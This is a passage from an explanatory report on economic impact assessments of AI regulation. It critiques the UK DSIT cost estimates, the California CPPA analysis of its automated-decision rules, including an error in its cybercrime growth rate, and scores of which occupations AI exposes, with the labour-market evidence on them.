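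The first number is the rise in trust on a five-point scale. The 40% comes from assuming that regulation affects two of the five kinds of risk that worry buyers. The last number converts lower perceived risk into purchases. At a 10% profit margin, the extra sales were worth £2.7 million in 2023. DSIT added £0.1 million because customers who trust AI more may share more data, which could make developers more productive.

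The estimates of trust come from conversations with AI experts, businesses and a government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. For EU-style rules, Frontier Economics assumed that a ban on harmful systems would add 0.25 points across the whole market. Transparency duties would add 0.5 points for the 8% of the market that is high-risk and for another 39% that deals directly with people. Three other provisions would add nothing. The consultants then took an average over all six:

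(0.25 × 100% + 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 39%) ÷ 6 = 0.08

Averaging the provisions' effects is an odd way to combine them. Deleting the three provisions with no effect would double the average to 0.16, although the public would see no difference. If the effects are additive, they total 0.49, six times the figure used. The ban accounts for more than half of that total, even though the consultants expected most people not to know about it.

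The evidence linking trust to purchases is weaker still. It comes from a 2021 paper by Qalati and colleagues, who surveyed an online panel in Pakistan about internet shopping. Frontier Economics treated perceived risk as the opposite of trust, and intention to buy as a guide to actual purchases. It then applied the result to a market whose size it had estimated from business spending, although businesses may not choose software the way consumers choose an online shop. Frontier acknowledged many of these weaknesses and recommended a UK study of AI purchases. DSIT gave its lowest confidence rating to both the rise in trust and the effect of that rise on purchases. The estimate of the only benefit in DSIT's totals therefore has little basis, and could as easily be too low as too high.

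### What the sensitivity tests covered

DSIT changed its assumptions one group at a time. The results below are again in millions of pounds over ten years.

| Assumption changed | Net result, option 2 | Net result, option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | −351 | −7,510 |
| Fewer firms act | −261 | −4,354 |
| More firms act | −519 | −10,537 |
| Twice as many AI systems per firm | −553 | −14,174 |
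| 33% high-risk instead of 8% | −786 | −21,861 |
| Weaker trust effect | −383 | −7,559 |
| Stronger trust effect | −265 | −7,379 |

Neither option shows a net benefit in any test, and option 3 is always far more expensive. DSIT took this as support for a light approach. But it never varied the assumption that compliance under option 2 costs 10% of the EU amount. At 30%, the net cost of option 2 would be about £755 million, more than double the central estimate. DSIT also didn't test any value for reduced harm, the benefit it expected to be greatest under option 3.

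### Models in which firms choose their response

Frontier Economics fixed each reaction in its model in advance. For example, developers always pass on half of a cost, whatever their competitors do. In a game theory model, each firm would instead choose what is best for it, given what the others will do.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider of a general-purpose AI model and two competing firms that adapt it for a particular use, such as legal advice. The provider charges the firms for fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data) and for using the fine-tuned model. The firms decide how much data to prepare and what to charge consumers.

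If a government makes prices easier to compare so that the two firms compete harder, an estimate that assumes fixed behaviour would count the lower prices as a gain for consumers. In the game, lower prices also reduce what a firm earns from a better product, so it may invest less in fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues find that consumers gain overall only if computing or preparing data is expensive, so the policy may stop helping consumers as computing gets cheaper.

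*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that favour "open" models, whose components other developers can inspect and adapt. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. In the paper, a regulator sets an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for models that fall short. A developer builds a model, and a specialist company improves it for a particular task. They bargain over how to share the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

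The developer is indifferent between meeting the threshold and keeping the model closed when

*p* = *θ* × [*a*₀ + *a*₁ × (*δ* − *ε* − *c*)]

Here *p* is the penalty, *θ* is the threshold, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work. *δ* is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, *ε* is its gain in reputation from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model, which users bear if the model is open. If the penalty is smaller, the developer keeps the model closed.

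If both performance levels are 1, *δ* is 0.9, *ε* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01 (all invented values), the bracket is 1.79. With the lenient threshold of 0.2, the developer opens the model if the penalty is above about 0.36. With the strict threshold of 0.4, the penalty must be above about 0.72. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore result in a partly open model under the lenient definition and a closed one under the strict definition.

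An estimate that assumed each developer's openness was fixed would miss this. It would count more penalties or compliance costs under the stricter definition, but not the loss of a model that would otherwise have been open. Qiu and colleagues also find that a very high threshold and penalty together can make the developer withdraw the model entirely, and that a moderate rule can benefit both companies if the original model is weak.

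Both papers derive their results from assumed cost and revenue functions, so neither gives a government a figure to use in an assessment. Qiu and colleagues also leave out safety risks and competition between developers. The papers are more useful for finding reactions to a policy that could reverse an estimate of its effects.

### What the UK did next

DSIT planned to start with voluntary principles and add the legal duty on regulators later, unless experience showed it was unnecessary. The government's February 2024 consultation response kept the voluntary start. The first version of the policy was therefore closer to option 1 with some central support than to option 2 as DSIT had costed it.

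Most of the predictions are hard to check. The UK did not adopt option 3, so nobody can compare its predicted £7.5 billion cost with an actual one. The EU's experience may eventually help test the estimated cost per system, but not the estimated number of UK firms affected.

The predicted rise in trust is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. If answers on the five-point scale typically vary by about one point, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two surveys to detect a change of 0.05 reliably. They would still have to separate the effect of the principles from everything else that changed opinions of AI after 2023.

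DSIT's baseline forecasts of the number of AI developers and their revenue are easier to check. They can be compared with studies like the one the UK government commissioned to help it monitor its policies, which included a survey of 250 AI businesses. DSIT also expected regulation to create business for companies that test and certify AI systems, and a later estimate of that market accompanied DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. Growth in that market would not show which of the three options was best, because DSIT had assumed the same small benefit under each.

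## How California ran its automated-decision rules through a model of the state economy

California simulated its whole economy, whereas the UK's market model left out most of the businesses that would have paid for EU-style rules. In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, completed an assessment of proposed rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). California law uses this term for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about people, such as software that rejects job applicants without anyone reading their applications.

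The rules were part of a package that would also require many businesses to carry out yearly cybersecurity audits and assess the privacy risks of handling personal data. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in 2027, its first year. In their model, this reduced the state's output by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs. The model projected that California would have 241,000 more jobs by 2036 than it would without the rules, but that recovery depends on a cybercrime forecast that contains a mathematical error.

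### What the automated-decision rules would cost

Under the 2024 draft, a business using ADMT for a significant decision, such as one about hiring or lending, had to tell people in advance, let them opt out (with some exceptions) and explain on request how it had used the technology. Behnke and colleagues assumed that setting this up would take a software developer 60 working days, at four to six hours a day and $91.14 an hour:

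60 × 4 × $91.14 = $21,874

60 × 6 × $91.14 = $32,810

The privacy law covers 52,326 California businesses. Most either have yearly revenue above about $28 million or handle the personal data of at least 100,000 people. Nobody knew how many used ADMT, so the analysts tested three possible shares. The table uses the midpoint, 300 hours, or $27,342 per business.

| Share of covered businesses using ADMT | Businesses | First-year cost ($ million) |
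|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | 358 |
| 50% | 26,163 | 715 |
| 100% | 52,326 | 1,431 |
| Average of the three | | 835 |

By taking the average, the analysts in effect assumed that 58% of covered businesses use ADMT, a figure not based on any survey. The 60 days are also their own judgement, based partly on what industry experts told them about audits and risk assessments. For later years, they assumed costs of 15–30% of the first year's, or $125–250 million a year.

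The estimate also uses the standard cost model, and it leaves out costs that arise after the developer has finished. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, point out that a business needs staff to decide the cases of people who opt out. They also note that the hourly rate excludes health insurance, pension contributions and similar costs, which add 30% or more. Adding 30% alone would raise the $835 million to about $1.1 billion. These criticisms are reasonable, although the memo gives no estimate of how many people would opt out.

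The automated-decision rules make up about a quarter of the package's $3.5 billion first-year cost. The other parts are the audits at $2.05 billion, updates to existing privacy rules at $369 million and risk assessments at $207 million.

### How the model works

Behnke and colleagues entered these costs into BEAR, a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model named after their firm, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research.

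The model starts with a social accounting table, which records who pays whom in a given year. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn 1 unit of money and spend all of it. Twenty produce data services and 80 produce everything else.

| Received by | Paid by data services | Paid by other industries | Paid by households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data services | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Other industries | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
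| Households | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 | |

Each row total equals the matching column total, because every payment is someone's income. BEAR's table uses 2022 data for 534 industries, which the analysts combined into 50. The table also includes governments, investment and trade with the rest of the world.

The modellers then write equations for how firms and households behave. BEAR uses production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution. With only labour (*L*) and capital (*K*), such a function is

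*Q* = *A* × (*a* × *L*ᵐ + (1 − *a*) × *K*ᵐ)¹ᐟᵐ

*Q* is output, *A* is productivity and *a* is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution, *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*), measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Households divide their income between goods and saving. Buyers treat Californian products and imports as similar but not identical, so they switch only partly when one becomes cheaper.

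The modellers then calibrate the model by choosing values such as *A* and *a* so that the equations reproduce the table exactly. One year's table doesn't show how people react to a price change, so the modellers have to take the elasticities from other research or assume them.

A CGE model also needs balancing assumptions. In BEAR, the modellers fix the government deficit and the state's trade balance with the outside world in advance, and require total investment to equal total saving. The baseline follows the California Department of Finance's forecasts of economic growth and population. The analysts then add the costs and benefits of the rules as a shock and solve the model again for each year from 2027 to 2036. The estimated effect is the difference between the two runs.

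In the small economy above, suppose that compliance takes up a tenth of the time of the workers in data services. Each now produces 0.9 units instead of 1, so the price *p* rises to 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. The share of their income that households spend on data services becomes

0.2 × *p*¹⁻ˢ ÷ (0.2 × *p*¹⁻ˢ + 0.8)

where *s* is now the elasticity of substitution between data services and other goods.

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers in data services | Data services produced | Fall in what wages can buy |
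|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.9 | 18.8 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 2.0% |

The rule draws workers into the regulated industry if customers find data services hard to replace, and drives workers out if customers can easily switch to something else. All 100 workers keep a job in every case only because the example assumes that anyone who leaves one industry immediately starts in the other.

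BEAR is less extreme, for example in treating old equipment as harder to move between industries than new equipment. Its technical appendix says the labour supply in each year is usually fixed, but employment falls in the results, so this version must let the labour supply vary somehow. Behnke and colleagues still assume that labour and investment can shift between industries relatively easily. They acknowledge in a footnote that individual workers may find it harder to move and that the model cannot track them. If a data broker in Los Angeles closes and its staff spend six months looking for work, the model may miss much of what they lose.

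### From $3.5 billion in costs to 98,000 lost jobs

In the model, the first-year compliance cost of $3.5 billion leads businesses to invest $31 billion less. Total sales fall by $50 billion, and gross state product, which excludes what firms buy from one another, falls by $27 billion. Employment falls by 98,000 full-time jobs, or less than half a percent. Each dollar of compliance cost therefore reduces investment by about $9 and state product by nearly $8.

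Behnke and colleagues attribute this amplification to the effect on profits. For example, if a firm with $100 million in revenue and $10 million in profit has to spend $1 million on compliance, the cost is only 1% of its revenue but reduces its profit by 10%. If the firm invests in proportion to its profit, its investment also falls by 10%.

The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to reconcile with the model's balancing assumptions. If investment equals saving, and the government deficit and trade balance are both fixed, households would have to save about $31 billion less in a year when the state's income fell by only $27 billion.

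The California Department of Finance (2024) also questioned the investment figures. It generally agreed with the assessment's method but objected to calling the initial fall in investment small, since it equalled 5.5% of all investment in the state. The department asked why investment would later rise by $257 billion, or nearly 36%.

The department also found a problem in the tax figures. The assessment put the gain in state tax revenue in 2036 at $6 billion, or 0.3%, which implies that California collects about $2 trillion a year. According to the department, $6 billion is 2–3% of state revenue. State product has usually been about 16 times tax revenue, but the model's projected gain in state product by 2036 was 46 times its projected gain in tax revenue.

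The table shows the direct costs and benefits behind these results, in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2030 come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*.

| Year | Direct cost | Direct benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 2036 | 0.5 | 66.3 |

Benefits exceed costs from 2028, but job losses grow to 126,000 in 2030, probably because firms cancel investment in 2027 and so have less equipment in later years. The benefits eventually outweigh this, as people and businesses that lose less money to criminals spend more. Behnke and colleagues estimate that about half of the extra demand goes to services that employ many people.

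In the model, state product is about $280 billion higher by 2036 and employment is 241,000 higher. That is almost $1.2 million of extra output per extra job, compared with about $276,000 of lost output per lost job in 2027, so most of the long-run gain must come from additional capital rather than workers.

### All the monetised benefits came from cybercrime

Behnke and colleagues expected the ADMT rules to reduce discrimination in hiring and give people more control over their data, but they found no data to put a monetary value on either. All the benefits they entered into the model came from the audits and risk assessments, which they expected to reduce cybercrime.

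The model therefore counts the costs of the ADMT rules but none of their benefits. Modeled alone, the rules would have shown a loss however much discrimination they prevented, and the positive result for the package is no evidence that they are worthwhile. A break-even analysis would have been more informative. The draft ADMT rules would have cost roughly $2.5 billion over ten years, so to break even they would have needed to be worth about $6.50 a year to each of California's 39 million residents.

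The analysts calculated the benefits from seven kinds of cybercrime that victims report to the FBI. The largest in the forecast are corporate data breaches and business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked email account to trick someone into transferring money. The formula was:

avoided losses = reported losses × 5 × 12.6%

For 2027, reported losses of $2.4 billion give a benefit of $1.5 billion. For 2036, reported losses of $105.2 billion give $66.3 billion.

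The factor of 5 comes from an FBI finding that only about 20% of the victims of the ransomware group Hive had reported the crime. Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. According to Genest and Williams, it accounted for only about 1% of the losses in 2023, and victims of other crimes may report more often. They also suspect that most unreported crimes are small, in which case multiplying the reported losses by 5 would exaggerate the total.

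The 12.6% figure is even less related to the rules. It comes from a 2023 IBM survey of data breaches. Breaches at organisations that largely failed to comply with security regulations cost $5.05 million on average, 12.6% more than the overall average. Such organisations may have weak security for many reasons, and the comparison does not measure the effect of a government requiring an audit. Genest and Williams add that a study cited in the assessment found no evidence that strong audit processes led to fewer successful attacks.

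The timing is also questionable, because the draft gave businesses 24 months to complete their first audit, but the assessment counts the full 12.6% reduction from the first year.

### The error in the growth rate

To project cybercrime without the rules, Behnke and colleagues divided the total percentage growth in reported losses between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, then compounded the result annually. These steps are inconsistent because compounding a simple average overstates the growth.

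Suppose losses quadruple in seven years, an increase of 300%. Dividing 300% by seven gives 42.9% a year, but losses that compound at that rate grow to about 12 times their original size in seven years. The correct yearly rate is the seventh root of 4, minus 1, which is 21.9%. Over the next 13 years, the wrong rate multiplies losses by about 103 and the correct rate by about 13.

Genest and Williams identified this error in November 2024. The assessment also divided by eight years instead of the seven years of growth between 2016 and 2023, which offsets a small part of the error. The next table shows how their corrections change the figures for the two largest crimes.

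| Crime | Yearly growth in the assessment | Corrected yearly growth | Growth 2023–2036 in the assessment | Corrected growth 2023–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 44.8% | 24.3% | 123-fold | 17-fold |
| Corporate data breach | 66.1% | 30.0% | 733-fold | 30-fold |

With the corrected rates, Genest and Williams put reported losses in 2036 at $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion. Their arithmetic is sound. The assessment's totals for 2027 and 2036 and its two main growth rates imply reported losses of about $0.5 billion in 2023. At the corrected rates, those losses would grow to about $9 billion in 2036.

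Comparing the forecast with past losses would have revealed the problem. Between 2019 and 2023, victims across the United States reported losses of $37.4 billion to the FBI from all kinds of internet crime. The assessment forecasts that Californians will report nearly three times as much in a single year from only seven kinds. With unreported crime included, its forecast for California exceeds $520 billion in 2036. Genest and Williams argue that businesses facing such losses would spend heavily on security with or without new rules.

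Governments may also need better cybercrime figures to decide how much AI-enabled cybercrime should trigger new safeguards. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that anyone making that decision first needs to know how much cybercrime there is today.

### Does the correction reverse the result?

Genest and Williams conclude that the rules would probably cause a substantial net loss, but the averaging error alone does not show this. The table gives the benefits, in billions of dollars, under different assumptions. The ten-year totals in the last three rows are approximate.

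| Assumption | Reported losses in 2036 | Benefit in 2036 | Benefit 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the assessment | 105.2 | 66.3 | 186 |
| Corrected growth | 9.2 | 5.8 | 25 |
| Corrected growth, no unreported crime | 9.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Losses stay at their 2023 level | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 |

The direct cost over the same ten years was $9.7 billion. After the correction, the benefit is still about two and a half times the cost if the other assumptions are right. The package would break even if it reduced cybercrime losses by about 5%. If victims reported every crime, it would need a reduction of about 24% to break even, nearly twice what the assessment assumed. The result therefore depends on the share of crime that goes unreported and on what audits achieve, and the evidence on both is weak.

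The memo also has faults. It puts the corrected benefit for 2036 at $6.7 billion, but $9.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% is $5.8 billion. To show how much the rules might cost in lost innovation, it cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise world output by 7%, which for California would be about $400 billion a year by 2036. Genest and Williams say that stifling even a small fraction of this would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. But the Goldman Sachs figure is an estimate of AI's possible effect, and the memo doesn't estimate how much notices and opt-outs would reduce AI use.

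Their criticism of the baseline is stronger. Behnke and colleagues reasoned that the new rules would stop few projects, because existing law already required most of the protections, and used this to estimate the cost of the risk assessments. But they credited the same rules with a large fall in crime when they estimated the benefits. Costs and benefits need to be measured against the same baseline, as with the EU's AI Act.

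### The revised rules and figures

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted a narrower version of the rules in July 2025. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the changes. The draft had extended to technology that substantially helps a person decide, while the final rules cover only technology used without meaningful human involvement to make significant decisions in finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Citing its own knowledge and expertise, the agency estimated that 10% of covered businesses, or 5,233, would have to comply with the automated-decision rules.

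Together with lighter audits and other changes, this halved the estimated direct cost over ten years, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

| Part of the package | Ten-year cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 3,438 | 71% |
| Risk assessments | 621 | 13% |
| ADMT | 448 | 9% |
| Updates to existing rules | 328 | 7% |

Part of the saving comes from a new baseline rather than a lighter rule. In 2024 the analysts assumed that businesses already using a recognised security framework would need 30% fewer hours for an audit. The agency later applied this reduction to every business, because existing law already requires reasonable security. If businesses already meet that requirement, the audits should also prevent less crime, but the agency did not lower its estimate of the benefits accordingly.

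The agency also deleted a requirement for businesses to check that tools analysing people's faces, voices or bodies work as intended and do not discriminate. The 2024 assessment put no monetary value on fairer decisions, so removing the requirement could lower the estimated cost without lowering the estimated benefit.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's estimate of the rules' benefits over ten years rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the agency expected the slower introduction of audits to delay some benefits. The agency attributes the rise to the cumulative reduction in cybercrime once the rules are fully in place. A simpler explanation is that the ten-year period now runs from 2028 to 2037 instead of from 2027 to 2036. Extending the 2024 calculation by a year gives benefits of about $103 billion for 2037 and $288 billion for the new period, close to the agency's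 $111 billion and $282 billion. By the same method, postponing the rules by another year would add about $160 billion to their estimated benefits.

The California Privacy Protection Agency does not mention the averaging error when it explains the new figures, and their size suggests that the error remains. With the corrected growth rates, the benefit would be about $7 billion in 2037 and $32 billion over the ten years, before allowing for the slower introduction of audits. The agency answered individual comments in separate appendices, including *FSOR Appendix B*, where it rejects a complaint that its key definitions are too broad.

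The forecast of job losses hardly changed. The agency expects 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028, compared with 98,000 fewer in the first year of the original estimate. It expects 358,000 more jobs in 2037. It reports that costs fall by 52% in the second year and are 81% lower by the tenth. If costs never rise from one year to the next, the first-year cost must be between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion, less than half the original $3.5 billion. The forecast would then imply at least twice as many lost jobs per dollar of cost as before, and the agency does not explain why.

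### Why the less stringent option appears to cost more

California agencies must also summarise their estimates on a standard form. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, completed in August 2025, lists a higher cost for the less stringent alternative than for the rules the agency adopted. The figures are ten-year totals in billions of dollars.

| Option | Benefit | Cost |
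|---|---|---|
| Adopted rules | 282 | 4.8 |
| Less stringent alternative | 60.1 | 7.8 |
| More stringent alternative | 186 | 19.6 |

The likely reason is that the agency updated the figures for its own rules but kept the 2024 figures for the alternatives. The $186 billion for the more stringent alternative exactly matches the 2024 estimate, which was the same for that alternative and the original proposal. The $60.1 billion also fits the 2024 calculation, in which the less stringent alternative had about a third of the proposal's benefits. That alternative's $7.8 billion cost was lower than the original proposal's $9.7 billion, as one would expect.

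Some of the difference is real, because the final rules are in one respect milder than the option labelled less stringent. That option would have applied the ADMT rules to between 20% and 80% of covered businesses, compared with 10% under the final version. But the estimate for that option did not use the new baseline for audits or the later ten-year period. The form makes the adopted rules look cheaper and far more beneficial than the alternatives partly because the agency calculated them differently. An official could not use these numbers to judge whether a lighter or stricter version would have been better.

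### What the first years could show

Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so nobody can yet compare the forecast with what happened. By April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027 for each type of activity, including the use of ADMT. Those counts will give a first indication of whether 5,233 was a reasonable estimate.

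The employment forecast will be harder to test. A loss of 92,000 jobs would be less than half a percent of California's employment, and many other things will change in the same year. The cybercrime forecast is more precise. The assessment predicts that Californians will report losses of $2.4 billion from the seven crimes in 2027, in 2022 prices, while the corrected growth rates give about $1.2 billion. The FBI's reports should show which is closer.

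## Scores of which jobs AI can affect

California's model could not track individual workers, so it could not show which of them would gain or lose. Exposure scores break the workforce down in more detail, with a separate rating for each occupation. Economists also use them in models of whole economies.

The scores have worked better for ranking occupations than for predicting how many jobs will disappear. At a large sample of US firms, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI according to recent scores. Total employment in these occupations has continued to grow, and AI may explain only part of the decline among young workers.

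### From a list of tasks to a score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most widely used scores. The team, based mainly at OpenAI, started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They put the task into one of three groups:

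- **Directly exposed:** the LLM alone could halve the time.
- **Exposed with added software:** the LLM could do so only if someone built further software around it.
- **Unexposed:** neither would halve the time.

An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks that are exposed. Of the three versions of the score, α counts only directly exposed tasks, β also counts each task that needs added software as half a task, and ζ counts each of those as a full task.

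Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed only with added software and three are unexposed:

α = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

β = (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5

ζ = (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7

The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. O\*NET labels tasks as core or supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks double weight. If the three directly exposed tasks were supplemental and the other seven were core, the scores would fall to 0.18, 0.41 and 0.65. The scores don't account for how long each task takes or, beyond the distinction between core and supplemental, how much it matters to the job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this gives some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

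The ratings are also uncertain. The human raters knew LLMs well but had little experience of most of the occupations. The team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the same tasks. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for whether a task was directly exposed, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.65 for whether it was exposed at all.

Eloundou and colleagues described the whole workforce by counting the workers in occupations above a given score. Under β, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. With the human ratings, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is 3% under α and 49% under ζ. The shares differ because α and ζ reflect different assumptions about how much software companies will build around the same LLM.

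Later indices have the same sensitivity. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares its new index with an existing benchmark. Average exposure is higher in the new index than in the benchmark if only direct exposure counts, but lower if tasks that need added software get a weight of 0.25 or more.

### How the ratings have changed since 2013

The modern debate began with *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). With the help of machine learning experts, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier on traits such as manual dexterity and originality, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of US jobs. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not estimate how many actually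 would be.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and found that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were at high risk. Accounting for differences between workers can lower the figure. For example, if an occupation has 100 workers with an average risk of 75%, Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high-risk. But if half have a risk of 90% and half 60%, only 50 are above the threshold.

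Other researchers replaced judgements about whole jobs with more specific evidence. In 2018, Felten, Raj and Seamans first published an index that links advances in AI to human abilities, such as reading comprehension, and then to the occupations that need those abilities. Webb (2020) compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. If many patents describe "diagnosing disease", for example, occupations that involve diagnosis get a higher score. Both methods rank occupations but do not estimate the share of jobs at risk.

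The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, published a more recent index in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). It combines the views of workers and experts with ratings by AI, and uses task descriptions from Poland's occupational classification. The ILO found that 25% of workers worldwide were in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3% were in its highest category. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that O\*NET's tasks reflect American workplaces, and that it has no separate category for the data workers, often in poorer countries, whose labour helps build AI systems. Using a non-American source avoids part of this problem, but no single country's list can describe work everywhere.

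The newest measures use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) introduced "observed exposure", which draws on actual use of the company's model, Claude, according to the news site TechInformed. *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*, a summary of the paper, reports that AI could in theory help with 94% of computer and mathematical work, but only 33% showed up in the usage records. The 33% figure reflects little of the use of other companies' models, so it could understate total use.

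| Score | What it rates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Occupations | 47% of US jobs at high risk |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Individual workers' jobs | 9% of jobs in 21 countries at high risk |
| Felten and colleagues, 2018 | Abilities that an occupation needs | A ranking |
| Webb, 2020 | Overlap between patents and tasks | A ranking |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Tasks that an LLM could speed up | 19% of US workers have at least half their tasks exposed |
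| ILO, 2025 | Tasks that generative AI could do | 25% of workers worldwide have some exposure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Tasks for which people use Claude | 33% of computer and mathematical work |

These percentages estimate different quantities, so the fall from 47% to 9% does not mean that AI became less threatening between 2013 and 2016.

Recent scores mostly rank occupations in a similar order. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) presents a UK index that has a rank correlation of 0.80 with Felten's index and about 0.75 with Eloundou's. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between an LLM score and Felten's index. However, the UK index has a rank correlation of only 0.31 with Webb's AI index and −0.47 with Webb's separate index for robots.

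They agree much less about the level of exposure. Lund and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues (2026), who applied Eloundou's rubric with three newer AI models as raters and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. A government can therefore have some confidence in a list of the most exposed occupations, but much less in an estimate of the share of all work that is exposed.

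### How well the scores have predicted jobs and unemployment

Frey and Osborne's estimate is hard to test because they gave neither a firm date nor a number of job losses. In a retrospective study summarised by Lund and colleagues, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested whether five established exposure measures, including Frey and Osborne's, could explain differences in unemployment risk between US occupations. No single measure explained them well, but a combination of measures explained 29.8% of the variation. Adding this combination to a model with education, skills and region raised the share explained from about 57% to 75.5%.

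The scores therefore contain useful information. But the combination gave more weight to the scores that proved most informative, and an official in 2013 could not have known which those would be.

An older example suggests caution about the total share of jobs that a score marks as vulnerable. Anthropic's paper cites a well-known measure of which jobs companies could move abroad. The measure classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs had healthy employment growth over the next decade.

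Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs that are more exposed to robots. This supports the idea that exposure matters over decades. However, the paper's exposure index dates from 2026, so the finding doesn't show that anyone could have forecast these changes.

**Unemployment.** There has been less time to test the newer scores. Lund and colleagues report that in the first version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee 2025), 10 more points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in these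 occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but those who were unemployed took longer to find new ones. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), at the Richmond Fed, likewise find larger falls in job-finding rates in highly exposed occupations.

Other studies find smaller effects or none. Anthropic's March 2026 paper found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though it found tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. The think tank EIG (2025) checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labour force, which would keep them out of the unemployment figures, and found that they were the least likely to do so. The Dallas Fed found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and the fall came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labour force.

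**Job advertisements.** The evidence from job postings varies by source. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found little sign that AI had reduced postings beyond the general slowdown in hiring. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reported a 29% gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations in September 2026, down from 40% in July. A measure that changes this much in two months is a weak basis for long-term policy.

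Two studies from September 2026 appear to conflict on how AI affects new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (US Census Bureau working paper, 2026) finds that graduates in the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees.

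Both can be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers recent graduates of every subject, so losses in a few subjects may barely change the average. Also, a programmer who takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed.

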